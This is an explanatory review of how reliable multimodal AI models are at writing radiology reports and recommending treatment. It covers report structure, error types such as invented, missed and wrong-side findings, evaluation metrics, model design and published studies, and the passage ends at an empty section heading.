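# Reliability of multimodal large language models in medical report generation and treatment recommendation

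## What a medical imaging report contains and what makes one reliable

A multimodal large language model (multimodal model for short) is a program that takes images as well as text and produces text. Given a chest X-ray, it can write the report that a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, would otherwise dictate. It can also answer a question about the image or suggest a treatment. These models are appealing partly because radiology departments are short of staff. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) describes chronic understaffing and rising demand in British departments. The practical question is when, if ever, anyone can act on the model's text without an expert checking it first.

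In their systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) found 101 studies and judged none to be at low risk of bias. Chest X-rays were the most common kind of image, the subject of 36 studies.

### The parts of a report

Radiology reports tend to follow a common order. This one is invented:

> **Indication:** Man, 67. Three days of fever and cough. Pneumonia?
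>
> **Comparison:** Chest X-ray 14 months ago.
>
> **Findings:** New opacity in the right lower lobe. Small right pleural effusion. New 9 mm nodule in the left upper lobe. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax.
>
> **Impression:** 1. Right lower lobe pneumonia with small effusion. 2. New left upper lobe nodule. Recommend chest CT.

An opacity is a patch of lung that looks whiter than it should, and an effusion is fluid around the lung. A nodule is a small round spot that may or may not be cancer. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung.

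The referrer, the doctor who asked for the scan, provides the indication. The radiologist uses it to decide what to look for and how to weigh the findings. How much it helps varies. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a study in which five experienced radiologists read the same plain X-rays twice, five months apart. Their mean accuracy was 77% without clinical information and 80% with it.

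The comparison line names the earlier images. Both uses of "new" in the findings depend on comparison with those images, and a new nodule is more worrying than one that has been unchanged for years. A model that receives only a single film has no basis for writing "new" or "unchanged".

The findings section records what the radiologist sees. Its main readers are other specialists, such as the chest physician who will manage a nodule or the radiologist who will compare the next scan with this one. Longer findings are not better. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that lists of irrelevant negative findings make a report less effective and lead to unnecessary tests. In the Seoul emergency department that Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, the median length of radiologists' reports was five words.

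The impression is for the referrer, who acts on it. A family doctor who read the impression above would prescribe antibiotics and order the CT, and a busy doctor might read nothing else in the report. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* calls for an impression in all but brief reports, with a specific diagnosis where possible and follow-up tests where appropriate. It also recommends making all reports readily available to patients, so the patient with the nodule may well read the report too.

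Some findings are too urgent to wait until someone opens the report. The American College of Radiology says that findings such as pneumothorax or a badly misplaced tube may warrant faster contact, such as a telephone call to the treating doctor. It asks radiologists to document that contact, preferably in the report or the patient's record, so a report may also show who was told about a finding.

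### Four tasks and three settings

A model could be given four different tasks for the same patient. To write the whole report from the image, it has to detect the nodule. To write an impression from findings that a radiologist has already dictated, it does not need the image, but it can still omit the nodule or misjudge its importance. Answering a question about the image, such as "is there a pneumothorax?", is a narrower task, and a correct "no" can leave the nodule unmentioned. Recommending treatment requires information that an X-ray does not show. The choice of antibiotic, for example, depends on allergies, kidney function and local guidelines.

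A good result on one report-writing task is weak evidence of how well a model will do on another. Huang and colleagues therefore separated these tasks. Of their studies, 61 tested generating reports from images, 29 tested drafting or structuring reports, and 11 tested writing impressions or conclusions from existing text.

How the model's output is used matters as much as the task. In the most cautious arrangement, the model drafts a report, and a radiologist checks it against the images, edits it and signs it. The Royal College of Radiologists expects, at a minimum, a named human author to review, verify and approve everything AI contributes and to be responsible for the final report.

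In unreviewed use, the text is used in a patient's care without an expert having looked at that case. The boundary between reviewed and unreviewed use is not always clear, because radiologists have long issued preliminary reports that guide immediate treatment before a final report exists. If an emergency doctor acts at 3 a.m. on a draft that nobody has checked, that is unreviewed use, even if a radiologist signs the draft at 9 a.m.

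In the third setting, a patient asks a chatbot about a scan. The patient usually has no specialist to consult, may upload only one of hundreds of images, and has little way of telling whether a fluent answer is good.

Huang and colleagues class 66 of the 101 studies as "autonomous generation", which means only that the model wrote its text before any human evaluated it. This classification is weak evidence about use in care without human review, because only five of the 101 studies were prospective or took place in real-world conditions.

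### Kinds of error

Researchers who grade generated reports mostly sort errors into similar categories. The instructions in *FineRadScore* (2024), a method for correcting reports line by line, list six: a false finding, an omitted finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that is not in the reference report, and an omitted comparison describing a change.

An omission is a clinically relevant finding or action that the output leaves out. The harm is usually delay. Brady cites a 1999 study of lung cancer on chest X-rays in which radiologists had missed 19% of the tumours. The missed tumours had a median diameter of 16 mm, and the median delay in diagnosis was 472 days. A model that overlooks a tumour can delay diagnosis in the same way.

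Invented content, which most papers call hallucination, is a statement that the input does not support. Lim and colleagues describe the case of a 26-year-old man with chest pain and a large pneumothorax. MedVersa, one of the five models they tested, described the pneumothorax correctly but added a statement about communication with a physician, which no X-ray could support. Radiologists do record urgent phone calls in their reports, so a doctor who read that statement could reasonably assume that the treating team already knew about the pneumothorax, and not call them. Studies differ on whether a false finding, such as a pneumothorax that is not there, also counts as hallucination.

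A location error puts a real finding in the wrong place. If the report puts a right-sided effusion on the left, a doctor may push a drainage needle into the healthy side. The Royal College of Radiologists lists wrong-side errors among those that careful proofreading should catch, along with missed negatives, such as "no pneumothorax" written without the "no". Some location errors are less serious. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for generated chest X-ray reports, treats naming the wrong lung as significant and confusing "apical" with "lateral" within one lobe as negligible.

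Wrong severity means the right finding at the wrong size or grade. If a report calls a breathless patient's large effusion "small", the patient may be sent home without having it drained. *CRIMSON* again treats minor differences as harmless, such as "tiny" for "small", and counts a measurement error as significant only if it exceeds 2 mm for a nodule under 6 mm or 4 mm for a larger one.

A clinically significant error is one likely to change the patient's care, and it can take any of these forms. In the invented report, leaving out "heart size normal" would not affect the man's care, but leaving the nodule out of the impression could mean he misses the CT scan that would find a cancer early. The same finding can matter for one patient and not another. Baharoon and colleagues grade calcium in the wall of the aorta as expected at age 75 but possibly needing action at 25.

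It is also hard to predict which errors radiologists will consider clinically significant. The benchmark in *RadMatch* (2026) uses reports with planted errors, all of which were intended to be clinically significant. Four radiologists who did not know the plan marked the reports and graded 71% of the added findings insignificant.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a reader or program correctly identifies as having it. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the reader or program correctly clears. A test can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a program that flags every patient has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

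*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* evaluated software that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans but does not write reports. The software alone had a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 87.4%, compared with 98.9% and 99.8% for radiologists who could see its output. The software missed bleeds in 45 patients and raised false alarms in 293, while the radiologists missed 12 and raised 4 false alarms.

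About a third of those scans showed a bleed. Where bleeds are rarer, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make a larger share of the software's warnings wrong. If only ten of 1,000 scans showed a bleed, the software would find nine or ten of them and raise about 125 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

Both measures need a reference standard, which is whatever the study treats as the truth. Lim and colleagues used a CT scan from the same day and checked it for 15 abnormalities with set definitions, such as a nodule of at least 4 mm. CT is a much better test than X-ray, so a nodule hidden behind the heart on the X-ray counts as a miss even for someone who read the X-ray perfectly.

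Many studies instead treat the original radiologist's report as correct. This takes little work, but anything the radiologist missed is then also missing from the standard used for scoring. *CRIMSON*, for instance, counts any abnormality absent from the reference report as a false finding, so a model would lose points for reporting a nodule that the radiologist had overlooked.

### RADPEER and the human baseline

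RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer review programme, gave radiologists a scale for scoring one another's work before there were models to evaluate. A radiologist who is reading a new scan reviews a colleague's interpretation of an earlier one and scores it. The scores below follow the College's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*.

| Score | The reviewer's view of the earlier reading | Likely to matter clinically? |
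|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees | Not applicable |
| 2a | Disagrees, but the miss is understandable | No |
| 2b | Disagrees, but the miss is understandable | Yes |
| 3a | Disagrees, and a radiologist should get this right most of the time | No |
| 3b | Disagrees, and a radiologist should get this right most of the time | Yes |

Researchers have adopted the scale for generated reports, usually giving the share of 3b scores as the main result. Lim and colleagues also count 2b and 3b scores together, which is stricter because it includes every clinically significant miss, even the understandable ones.

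Radiologists can disagree widely when they use this scale. *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012) had 21 specialist radiologists score the same 25 cases, all from a file of known discrepancies. Their agreement was 0.11 on the kappa statistic, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 20 of the 25 cases, they disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy at all. Comparing 3b rates from different panels therefore reveals little. The rates are more useful when the same raters score human and machine reports side by side without knowing which is which, because any quirks in their scoring then affect both.

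Radiologists also disagree when interpreting scans. Brady puts the everyday error rate at 3–5% of imaging studies. He also describes an experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the first report. They had major disagreements with a colleague's earlier reading in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%.

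Error, where the radiologist should have got the answer right, is distinct from discrepancy, where competent people can differ. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* describes a clear error. A man of 48 fell two metres, and the on-call radiologist reported one fracture in a neck vertebra but missed another in the same bone, beside an artery that supplies the brain. The missed fracture was found on a second look, and the artery was unharmed. In many everyday disagreements, though, nobody ever learns who was right.

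A model's error rate means little without knowing who the model was compared with. A night-shift trainee and a chest specialist set different standards, as do a radiologist who had the patient's history and earlier films and one who had neither. Even on the same films, a model and a radiologist may make different mistakes. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), expert raters found clinically significant errors only in the radiologist's report in some cases and only in the model's in others.

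### What an average leaves out

The number of errors per report doesn't show how serious the errors are. Suppose one model makes a trivial error in every second report, while another writes 990 flawless reports out of 1,000 but misses a life-threatening pneumothorax in each of the other ten. The second model makes one-fiftieth as many errors per report, but no emergency department would want it working alone.

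Real data show the same pattern, though less starkly. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with trainees' overnight readings in 144 of 993 CT and MRI scans (14.5%). Of these disagreements, 18 were major and 88 were minor. A training scheme that halved the minor ones would cut the total by almost a third without preventing any of the major ones. A group of reports with more total errors can even have fewer clinically significant ones. The radiologists in *RadMatch* logged more errors in abdominal reports than in chest reports (841 against 741), but fewer clinically significant errors (198 against 262).

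*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single score that compares wording can penalise a dangerous change and a harmless rewording equally. In its examples, shortening "left upper lobe nodule" to "pulmonary nodule" changes the clinical meaning, but turning "hepatic lesion in segment 7" into "right hepatic lobe lesion" does not.

Weighting errors by severity helps. *CRIMSON* gives urgent findings a weight of 1, findings that need non-urgent action 0.5, minor findings 0.25 and benign findings 0. But one missed pneumothorax among 500 good reports barely changes a weighted mean, so an evaluation also needs to count severe errors separately and include enough cases for them to appear. If a model makes no severe errors in 300 reports, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, a hospital network that reads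 100,000 chest X-rays a year would send out about 1,000 reports with severe errors.

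## How a model turns an image into a report

Several of these errors come from how engineers build and train the models. Most multimodal models have three parts: an encoder that processes the image, a language model that writes the text, and a connector that joins them.

### From pixels to words

A digital chest X-ray is often 2,000 to 3,000 pixels wide, more than most encoders accept, so software shrinks it first. Google's MedGemma models take images of 896 by 896 pixels, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). If the X-ray covers 43 cm of the patient, a common detector width, each pixel in the shrunken image covers about half a millimetre. The 9 mm nodule in the invented report would be about 19 pixels wide.

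The encoder cuts the shrunken image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then adjusts each vector using the others, so the vector for one patch of lung also carries information about its surroundings. Engineers usually train the encoder on images paired with captions, so that an image's vector is similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions. This training teaches the encoder only the visual differences that captions mention.

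The connector converts the encoder's vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. In the simplest design, it is a single matrix W, which turns an image vector z into Wz. In *Aligning Findings with Diagnosis*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead and kept its design fixed while pairing different encoders with different language models. The choice of encoder made a modest difference. With the language model Llama, replacing a general encoder with one trained on X-rays raised the RadGraph F1 score for chest X-ray reports from 31.1 to 33.4 out of 100. RadGraph F1 measures how well the findings in a generated report match those in the radiologist's.

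By this point the image has been reduced to a small set of vectors, 256 per image in MedGemma 1.5 (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026). On a 43 cm X-ray, each vector covers a square about 27 mm wide. A vector holds many numbers, so it may still capture a small nodule, but it also has to represent everything else in the square.

The language model receives these vectors along with any text the user supplies, such as the indication or an earlier report. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

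### Why training rewards likely wording

The probability of a whole report is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(report | image, context) = ∏ₜ p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens, image, context)

The context is the text the user supplied. Standard training uses reports that radiologists have written. For each token in a report, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the radiologist used. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty. For a given p, the penalty is the same whether the token carries a diagnosis or is a matter of style.

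Suppose, for illustration, that 3 in 100 training films show a pneumothorax. A model that ignores the image and always gives "no pneumothorax" a probability of 97% has an average penalty of about 0.13 per report, using natural logarithms. Learning to detect every pneumothorax would reduce the penalty by only that 0.13. Now suppose that half the reports come from a hospital that writes "No pneumothorax" and half from one that writes "There is no pneumothorax". A model that learns to recognise the hospital, perhaps from a label in the corner of the film, reduces the penalty by about 0.69 per report, five times as much as it would by learning to detect every pneumothorax.

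Training rewards using the image wherever it helps to predict the next word. A huge effusion changes much of a report, so models learn to recognise one. Models are most prone to using stock phrases when a finding is rare or hard to see.

Errors can also build on each other. During training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in a radiologist's report, but in use it predicts from the tokens it has already written. Once it has wrongly written "right lower lobe opacity", it is likely to write "pneumonia" next, whatever the image shows.

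Zhao and colleagues argue that this kind of training leaves models relying more on language patterns than on the image, so they invent plausible findings such as effusions. They address this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several reports on the same film, a program scores them, and training makes reports like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score depends on 14 diagnostic labels instead of wording, and correctly marking a condition as present counts twice as much as correctly marking it as absent. But another program extracts the correct labels from the radiologist's report, so the model still gets no reward for finding something the radiologist missed.

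### LLaVA-Med

LLaVA-Med was an early attempt to turn a general chatbot into a medical one. Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) built it by training LLaVA, a general multimodal model, on figures from biomedical papers. The training took less than 15 hours on eight graphics processors.

Training had two stages. The first taught the model to reproduce the captions of 600,000 figures and updated only the connector. The second used conversations about 60,000 images and updated both the connector and the language model. The encoder stayed fixed in both stages. It was CLIP, a general-purpose encoder, as the review *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) notes. Li and colleagues also tried an encoder trained on biomedical images, which raised the average score on their question-answering tests from 73.9 to 75.4.

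GPT-4 wrote the conversations without seeing the images, but was instructed to write as if it could see them. It worked from the captions and, in one version, also from the sentences in each paper that mentioned the figure. Captions often include information that an image cannot show. For example, the caption of one chest X-ray in the paper describes "rapidly worsening" opacities, but a single film cannot show worsening. GPT-4 repeated the phrase when asked what the image showed. A model trained on such answers learns to make similar claims.

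LLaVA-Med's own answers about that film show how it favors likely wording. When asked which devices the patient had, it replied that they "may include" breathing tubes, central venous catheters or pulmonary artery catheters. The caption mentions only a breathing tube, and the other devices are ones that intensive care patients often have.

Li and colleagues' main test of conversation used 193 questions about 50 new images. GPT-4 marked the answers, again without seeing the images, using the captions and what the papers said about each figure. The best version of LLaVA-Med scored 50.2% of the marks that GPT-4 gave its own answers, compared with 36.1% for the original LLaVA.

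Li and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Med on three standard sets of questions about medical images. After further training on each set, it answered 84%, 85% and 91% of the closed questions correctly. A comparable version without that training scored 61%, 52% and 54%. Most closed questions call for a yes or a no, so the lower scores are not far above guessing, and most of the final margin over guessing came from training on the same kind of question. They did not test whether LLaVA-Med could write a radiology report.

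### Med-Gemini

A year later, Google tested report writing directly. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) describes Med-Gemini, a family of models built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's researchers trained the models on more than 7 million samples from 3.7 million medical images and cases, including about 364,000 chest X-ray images and 658,000 CT volumes with their reports. Unlike Li and colleagues, they retrained the encoder as well as the language model. They made separate encoders for two-dimensional images, three-dimensional scans and genetic data. For CT, they reused Gemini's ability to process video, treating slices as frames. In a further stage, they trained the model to follow instructions.

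Seven radiologists compared each of the model's X-ray reports with the original report, without knowing which was which. The X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital that also supplied training data, and from an Indian hospital group that did not. The researchers then dropped two of the seven radiologists because they agreed too little with the two chest specialists among the seven. A single radiologist rated the reports on 92 CT scans of the head and neck.

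| Scans | As good as the original or better, normal scans | As good as the original or better, abnormal scans | Would lead to correct care, all scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | 57% | 43% | 72% |
| Chest X-rays, India | 96% | 65% | 88% |
| Head and neck CT | 15% | 18% | 53% |

The Boston figures mean that more than a quarter of the generated reports would not have led to correct care. The actual share is somewhat higher, because the X-ray percentages exclude ratings in which neither the generated report nor the original would have done so. The Indian results look much better, but each set of ratings compares the model's reports with that hospital's own. If the Indian originals were less detailed, they would have been easier to match.

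The CT results were much worse. Some generated CT reports would have led to the wrong care where the original reports would not. About half of these missed a finding, and the rest invented one, such as a cyst or a bleed beneath the skull. One published example also repeats stock phrases, ruling out bleeding four times in slightly different words. It lists an old infarct (an area of dead tissue after a stroke) and, a sentence later, states that there is no infarction.

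Google's researchers presented the models as promising but not ready for care. The companion paper *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) shows a model and a family doctor discussing a chest X-ray, but warns that the model was not suitable for such use without further research.

### The systems that followed

Google continued this work in MedGemma, whose weights (the numerical values learned in training) are public. The first version, released in 2025, handled only flat images. Version 1.5 added support for CT and MRI volumes and for comparing X-rays taken at different times. MedGemma 2 came out on 3 December 2026, and *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) describes it as a model developers can use to build clinical tools on servers or offline devices. According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), it can consult patient records and cite guidelines, and its smaller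 version scores 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1%. MedQA consists of written exam questions, so the gain shows better medical knowledge but does not show that the model reads scans better.

Other open models differ mainly in what they accept and produce. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 writes findings for chest X-rays and can mark where each one appears on the image. MedVersa uses its language model to direct separate vision modules, for example to outline a lesion. Lingshu, from Alibaba, covers many kinds of medical images, including microscope slides. A hospital can run open models on its own computers and retrain them on its own reports, which also trains them to write in its house style.

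Commercial radiology models include AIRead, First Read and Harrison.Rad 1.5. Harrison.Rad 1.5, from Harrison.ai, covers mammograms and plain X-rays of most of the body, and is available only for research. Companies tend to disclose less about how their models work. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) outlines the training but deliberately omits the internal architecture.

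General frontier models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, can also read medical images, although their makers did not build them for radiology. Their broad knowledge helps more on some tasks than on others. Sellergren and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% on MedXpertQA, a set of hard medical exam questions, some with images, while MedGemma 1.5 scored only 26.4%. On chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR, MedGemma did better, with a RadGraph F1 of 27.2 against Gemini's 20.8. MedGemma had trained on reports from the hospital that produced the MIMIC-CXR reports, so part of its lead may come from having learned its radiologists' writing style.

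The text that accompanies an image can change a model's diagnosis. Mall and colleagues gave four models an X-ray showing countless cancer deposits in both lungs. Without the clinical history, Harrison.Rad identified the cancer, but GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 suggested infection. With the history, Gemini and Claude switched to cancer, while GPT-5.4 still reported pneumonia. Radiologists benefit from history too, but when a model gets the diagnosis right only after reading the history, the correct report doesn't show how much came from the X-ray.

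### The three stages of Harrison.Rad 1.5

Training has moved far from the figure captions used for LLaVA-Med. For Harrison.Rad 1.5, its developer first trained a language model on radiology reports alone. This teaches the model vocabulary and report structure, but also the reports' stock phrases, before it is trained on any images.

The second stage trained the encoder on about six million pairs of images and reports. Ordinary matching is too easy, because an encoder can tell a knee report from a chest report without learning anything about disease. Mall and colleagues therefore added "hard negatives", wrong descriptions that read much like the right one but differ in a clinically important way, such as "small left effusion" instead of "small right effusion". These became harder to reject as training went on. Hard negatives should help most with errors of location and severity, where a single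 word can change a patient's care.

In the third stage, the company trained the combined model on conversations it had built from real cases. The conversations covered tasks such as describing a finding, checking a suspected one and comparing a film with an earlier one. In all, training used about 6.5 million imaging studies and 18 million conversations. The company added extra examples of rare conditions, which counters the pull towards "normal" described above, but a model trained on too many of these examples may overestimate how common the conditions are.

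Harrison.ai also intervenes while the model is writing, using a method that draws on contrastive decoding. This technique compares two sets of probabilities for the next token. In one form, the first set is based on the real image and the second on a distorted copy. A token that is equally likely with both images probably depends little on what the image shows, so the technique gives it less weight.

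Mall and colleagues tested Harrison.Rad 1.5 on a mock version of the exam that British radiologists take. Each short-case paper had 25 abnormal X-rays. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 8 of 16 papers, and an extended version that can use the company's other models passed 10. None of the general models passed any. On an older format, in which about half the X-rays are normal, Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 17 of 70 papers and the extended version passed 11. Mall and colleagues attribute the extended version's lower score to its more detailed answers, which lose marks on normal X-rays.

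These results are better evidence that specialised training helps than of how much it helps. The company wrote the mock exam, and a language model marked the short-case answers. Some competitors were also at a disadvantage, because GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off and Claude Opus 4.7 was limited to 100 tokens per answer, compared with 300 for Harrison.Rad.

### Which design choices invite which errors

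Shrinking an X-ray removes fine detail first. The edge of a small pneumothorax can be a line less than a millimetre wide, and a hairline fracture can be thinner still. At half a millimetre per pixel, such a line may blur into its surroundings, and the model is then most likely to report that nothing is there. Med-Gemini, which worked with images of 768 by 768 pixels, detected fractures poorly. On one outside set of chest X-rays, its F1 score for fractures, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right, was 5.5 out of 100, compared with 27.8 for a specialised program. Resolution may not be the main cause, however. Google's researchers point out that fractures were rare in that set and look quite different from other findings.

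CT scans also lose shades of grey. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, from about −1,000 for air to more than 1,000 for dense bone, but MedGemma's encoder distinguishes only 256 shades per colour channel. If those shades cover the whole range, each spans about 8 units, and the brain's grey and white matter, roughly 10 units apart, look almost identical. Sellergren and colleagues therefore give the encoder three versions of each slice, one in each colour channel. The blue channel covers only 0 to 80 units, which makes fresh bleeding in the brain much easier to see.

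A CT scan can have hundreds of slices, and each one uses memory. *Automated radiology report generation* (Huang, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists combining slices and the amount of computation required among the main obstacles to generating reports on three-dimensional scans. MedGemma 1.5 takes at most 85 slices per query. It would keep about one slice every 3.5 mm from a chest scan with 300 slices 1 mm apart, so a 3 mm nodule could fall between two of the kept slices. If the query includes two versions of the scan, they share the 85 slices, leaving gaps of about 7 mm in each. Med-Gemini received only one series of images per CT study, while the radiologist who graded its reports could look at every series.

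Training on single slices creates another problem. To teach Med-Gemini about individual CT slices, Google's researchers took the sentence in each report that referred to a particular slice, plus the sentence after it. The second sentence may well describe another slice. Even a perfect description of one slice cannot rule out disease elsewhere, so a patient who uploads one image to a chatbot and reads "no nodule" learns very little about the rest of the lung.

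Models learn to invent comparisons when they are trained on reports without the earlier scans those reports refer to. In a CT report in the Med-Gemini paper, a radiologist wrote that the brain is "not significantly changed since 2015". A model that sees only the current scan cannot work this out, but training still penalises it for giving those words a low probability. After thousands of such reports, the model tends to write "unchanged". Sellergren and colleagues removed mentions of change over time from chest X-ray reports in one stage of MedGemma 1.5's training.

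The other solution is to supply the earlier X-ray. Given two X-rays and asked whether a condition had improved, stayed the same or worsened, MedGemma 1.5 was right 65.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. But hospitals will not always have an earlier X-ray. Alfattni (2026), in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, recommends that evaluations also show how a model performs when some of its inputs are missing or conflict.

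Reports also describe findings from views that the model never receives. Radiologists often take a second chest X-ray from the side, but Med-Gemini wrote its reports from the frontal view alone. In one example, it reported that the chest was deeper than normal from front to back, which radiologists usually judge from the side view. The reviewing radiologist called this a hallucination. The patient had overinflated lungs, which often go with a deep chest, so the finding was plausible and could have been true.

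Some sentences in training reports are not about images. One of the radiologists' reports in the same paper ends with a record of a phone call to a doctor. Training on such reports probably explains why MedVersa invented contact with a physician in its report on the young man with a pneumothorax. Radiologists are most likely to phone about urgent findings, so a model that learns this pattern will tend to invent calls in the cases where someone needs to make one.

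## Invented, missed and misplaced findings

### Invented disease

A model that has learned likely wording sometimes describes a likely disease that the patient does not have. Readers cannot detect the error from the text alone, because "small left pleural effusion" reads the same whether or not the effusion exists. A doctor who believes the report may order an unnecessary CT scan, and a false report of a large pneumothorax could lead a doctor to insert a chest tube that the patient does not need.

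Invented findings also tend to fit the diagnosis the model gives. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images and asked for the most likely diagnosis. Gemini 2.0 did best, but 51.7% of its answers contained an invented finding or named the wrong type of scan or body part. Yet radiologists judged 95.6% of its descriptions plausible for the diagnosis it gave. Checking whether a report's findings fit its diagnosis is therefore a poor way to catch invented ones.

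Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, measured invented and missed findings on a larger scale. They gave six models 856 frontal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, 153 of them normal. Two models were commercial (GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three were open general models (InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL). The sixth, BiomedCLIP, picks matching findings from a list instead of writing text. They prompted each model three times per X-ray, to describe all findings, to say whether a named finding was present, and to give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image). This produced 15,408 outputs.

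A program compared each output with 12 findings extracted from the radiologist's report and flagged any output that added or left out at least one finding. The share of outputs flagged ranged from 61.9% for BiomedCLIP to 82.3% for Qwen2-VL, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini both at about 71%.

The prompt affected the results more than the model did. For the five models that write text, the program flagged 97–99% of differential diagnoses, 82–97% of full descriptions and 21–65% of answers to yes-or-no questions. The first figure is hard to interpret, since a good differential diagnosis includes diseases the patient may not have. The yes-or-no figures make some models look better than they are, because "yes" was the right answer to 79% of the questions. LLaVA-NeXT had an error rate of only 20.9%, but it answered "yes" to most questions. When Wang and Li gave equal weight to films with and without the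 finding, it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. Gemini scored 52.7% and GPT-5.1 74.2%.

A language model graded the severity of the errors and rated 51.9% of those on normal films as clinically dangerous, compared with 27.4–43.8% in the three groups of abnormal films. Part of this gap comes from the method. A normal film has no findings to omit, so its errors are mostly invented findings, and the grading scheme's example of a dangerous error is a pneumothorax invented on a normal film. The pattern also mostly disappears when the measure is the share of answers containing a dangerous error. By that measure, only Gemini did worse on normal films (66.7%) than on every group of abnormal films.

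Human checkers found 38 of 210 outputs free of errors, but the judge flagged 34 of those 38. The simpler program, which agreed with the checkers much better, still flagged 54.0% of GPT-5.1's answers about normal films and 89.1% of Gemini's.

### Scans, measurements and phone calls that never happened

Models learn from their training reports to refer to earlier scans. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of MIMIC-CXR in which more than 76% of the training reports mentioned an earlier examination.

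Li, Liu and colleagues also looked at which parts of the film influenced each word. In their examples, the area around the windpipe influenced "endotracheal", while the background or unrelated devices influenced "unchanged" and "stable". Reporting a worsening condition as stable can delay treatment, and reporting worsening that hasn't happened can lead to an unnecessary procedure.

Invented measurements mostly concern the endotracheal tube, which carries air from a ventilator into the windpipe. *FactCheXcker* (2024) examined reports from 11 models and found that this tube accounted for 78.3% of the measurements on average. Radiologists routinely note how far the tip is above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides, so a model learns to write phrases such as "4 cm above the carina". But after software shrinks the X-ray image, the model may be unable to tell how many millimetres a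 pixel covers. If the tube has slipped into the airway to the right lung, a doctor who reads "4 cm" has no reason to pull it back, and the left lung may collapse.

Invented calls to doctors, like the one in MedVersa's report, discourage real calls and also leave a false record that someone passed on the warning.

### Missed, misplaced and misread

The findings that models miss are often rare. Wang and Li found that the six models missed 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces. These percentages are rough because only 18 of the films showed a fracture and 21 a pneumothorax. The models most often invented lung opacities, effusions and enlarged hearts, which are all common.

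A much larger test had similar results. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet 10,675 chest X-rays, 2,379 of them with a pneumothorax, and asked only whether one was present. All three models had specificity above 0.90, but sensitivity was between 0.16 and 0.36. Even the best model missed nearly two-thirds of the large pneumothoraces. Programs built to detect pneumothorax do far better, so the X-rays contain enough information to find more of them. The three models tested are older ones, and none had special training in radiology.

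Models miss some findings partly because X-rays don't show them clearly. Lim and colleagues tested five models, and none found any of ten cases of miliary nodules, tiny spots throughout the lungs that can mean tuberculosis has spread. The hospital's radiologists also missed all ten on X-ray, though the nodules had shown up on CT.

When a model misses a finding, the report may leave it out entirely or wrongly rule it out with a stock phrase such as "no pneumothorax". The stock phrase is worse because a doctor who reads it will assume the question is settled, when they might still have checked the film if the report had left it out.

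Wrong-side errors are less common, making up about 3% of the errors that the judge in *HalluCXR* sorted by type. InternVL2 made 578 of the 1,299 wrong-side errors. They are easy to make because the two sides of the chest look similar and the patient's right lung appears on the left of the image. The error changes only one word of an otherwise accurate report, so standard training does little to prevent it and readers can easily overlook it.

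Models also describe devices that are not there. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 22 chest examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. Only three patients had support devices, but physicians found unsupported statements about devices or procedures in 15 of the baseline model's reports. Misjudging a real device can do more harm. If a model reports that a feeding tube is in the stomach when it is in the lung, a nurse may pump liquid food into the lung. The 12 findings in *HalluCXR* do not include devices, so its main error rates exclude these mistakes.

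### Why published rates range from 5% to 80%

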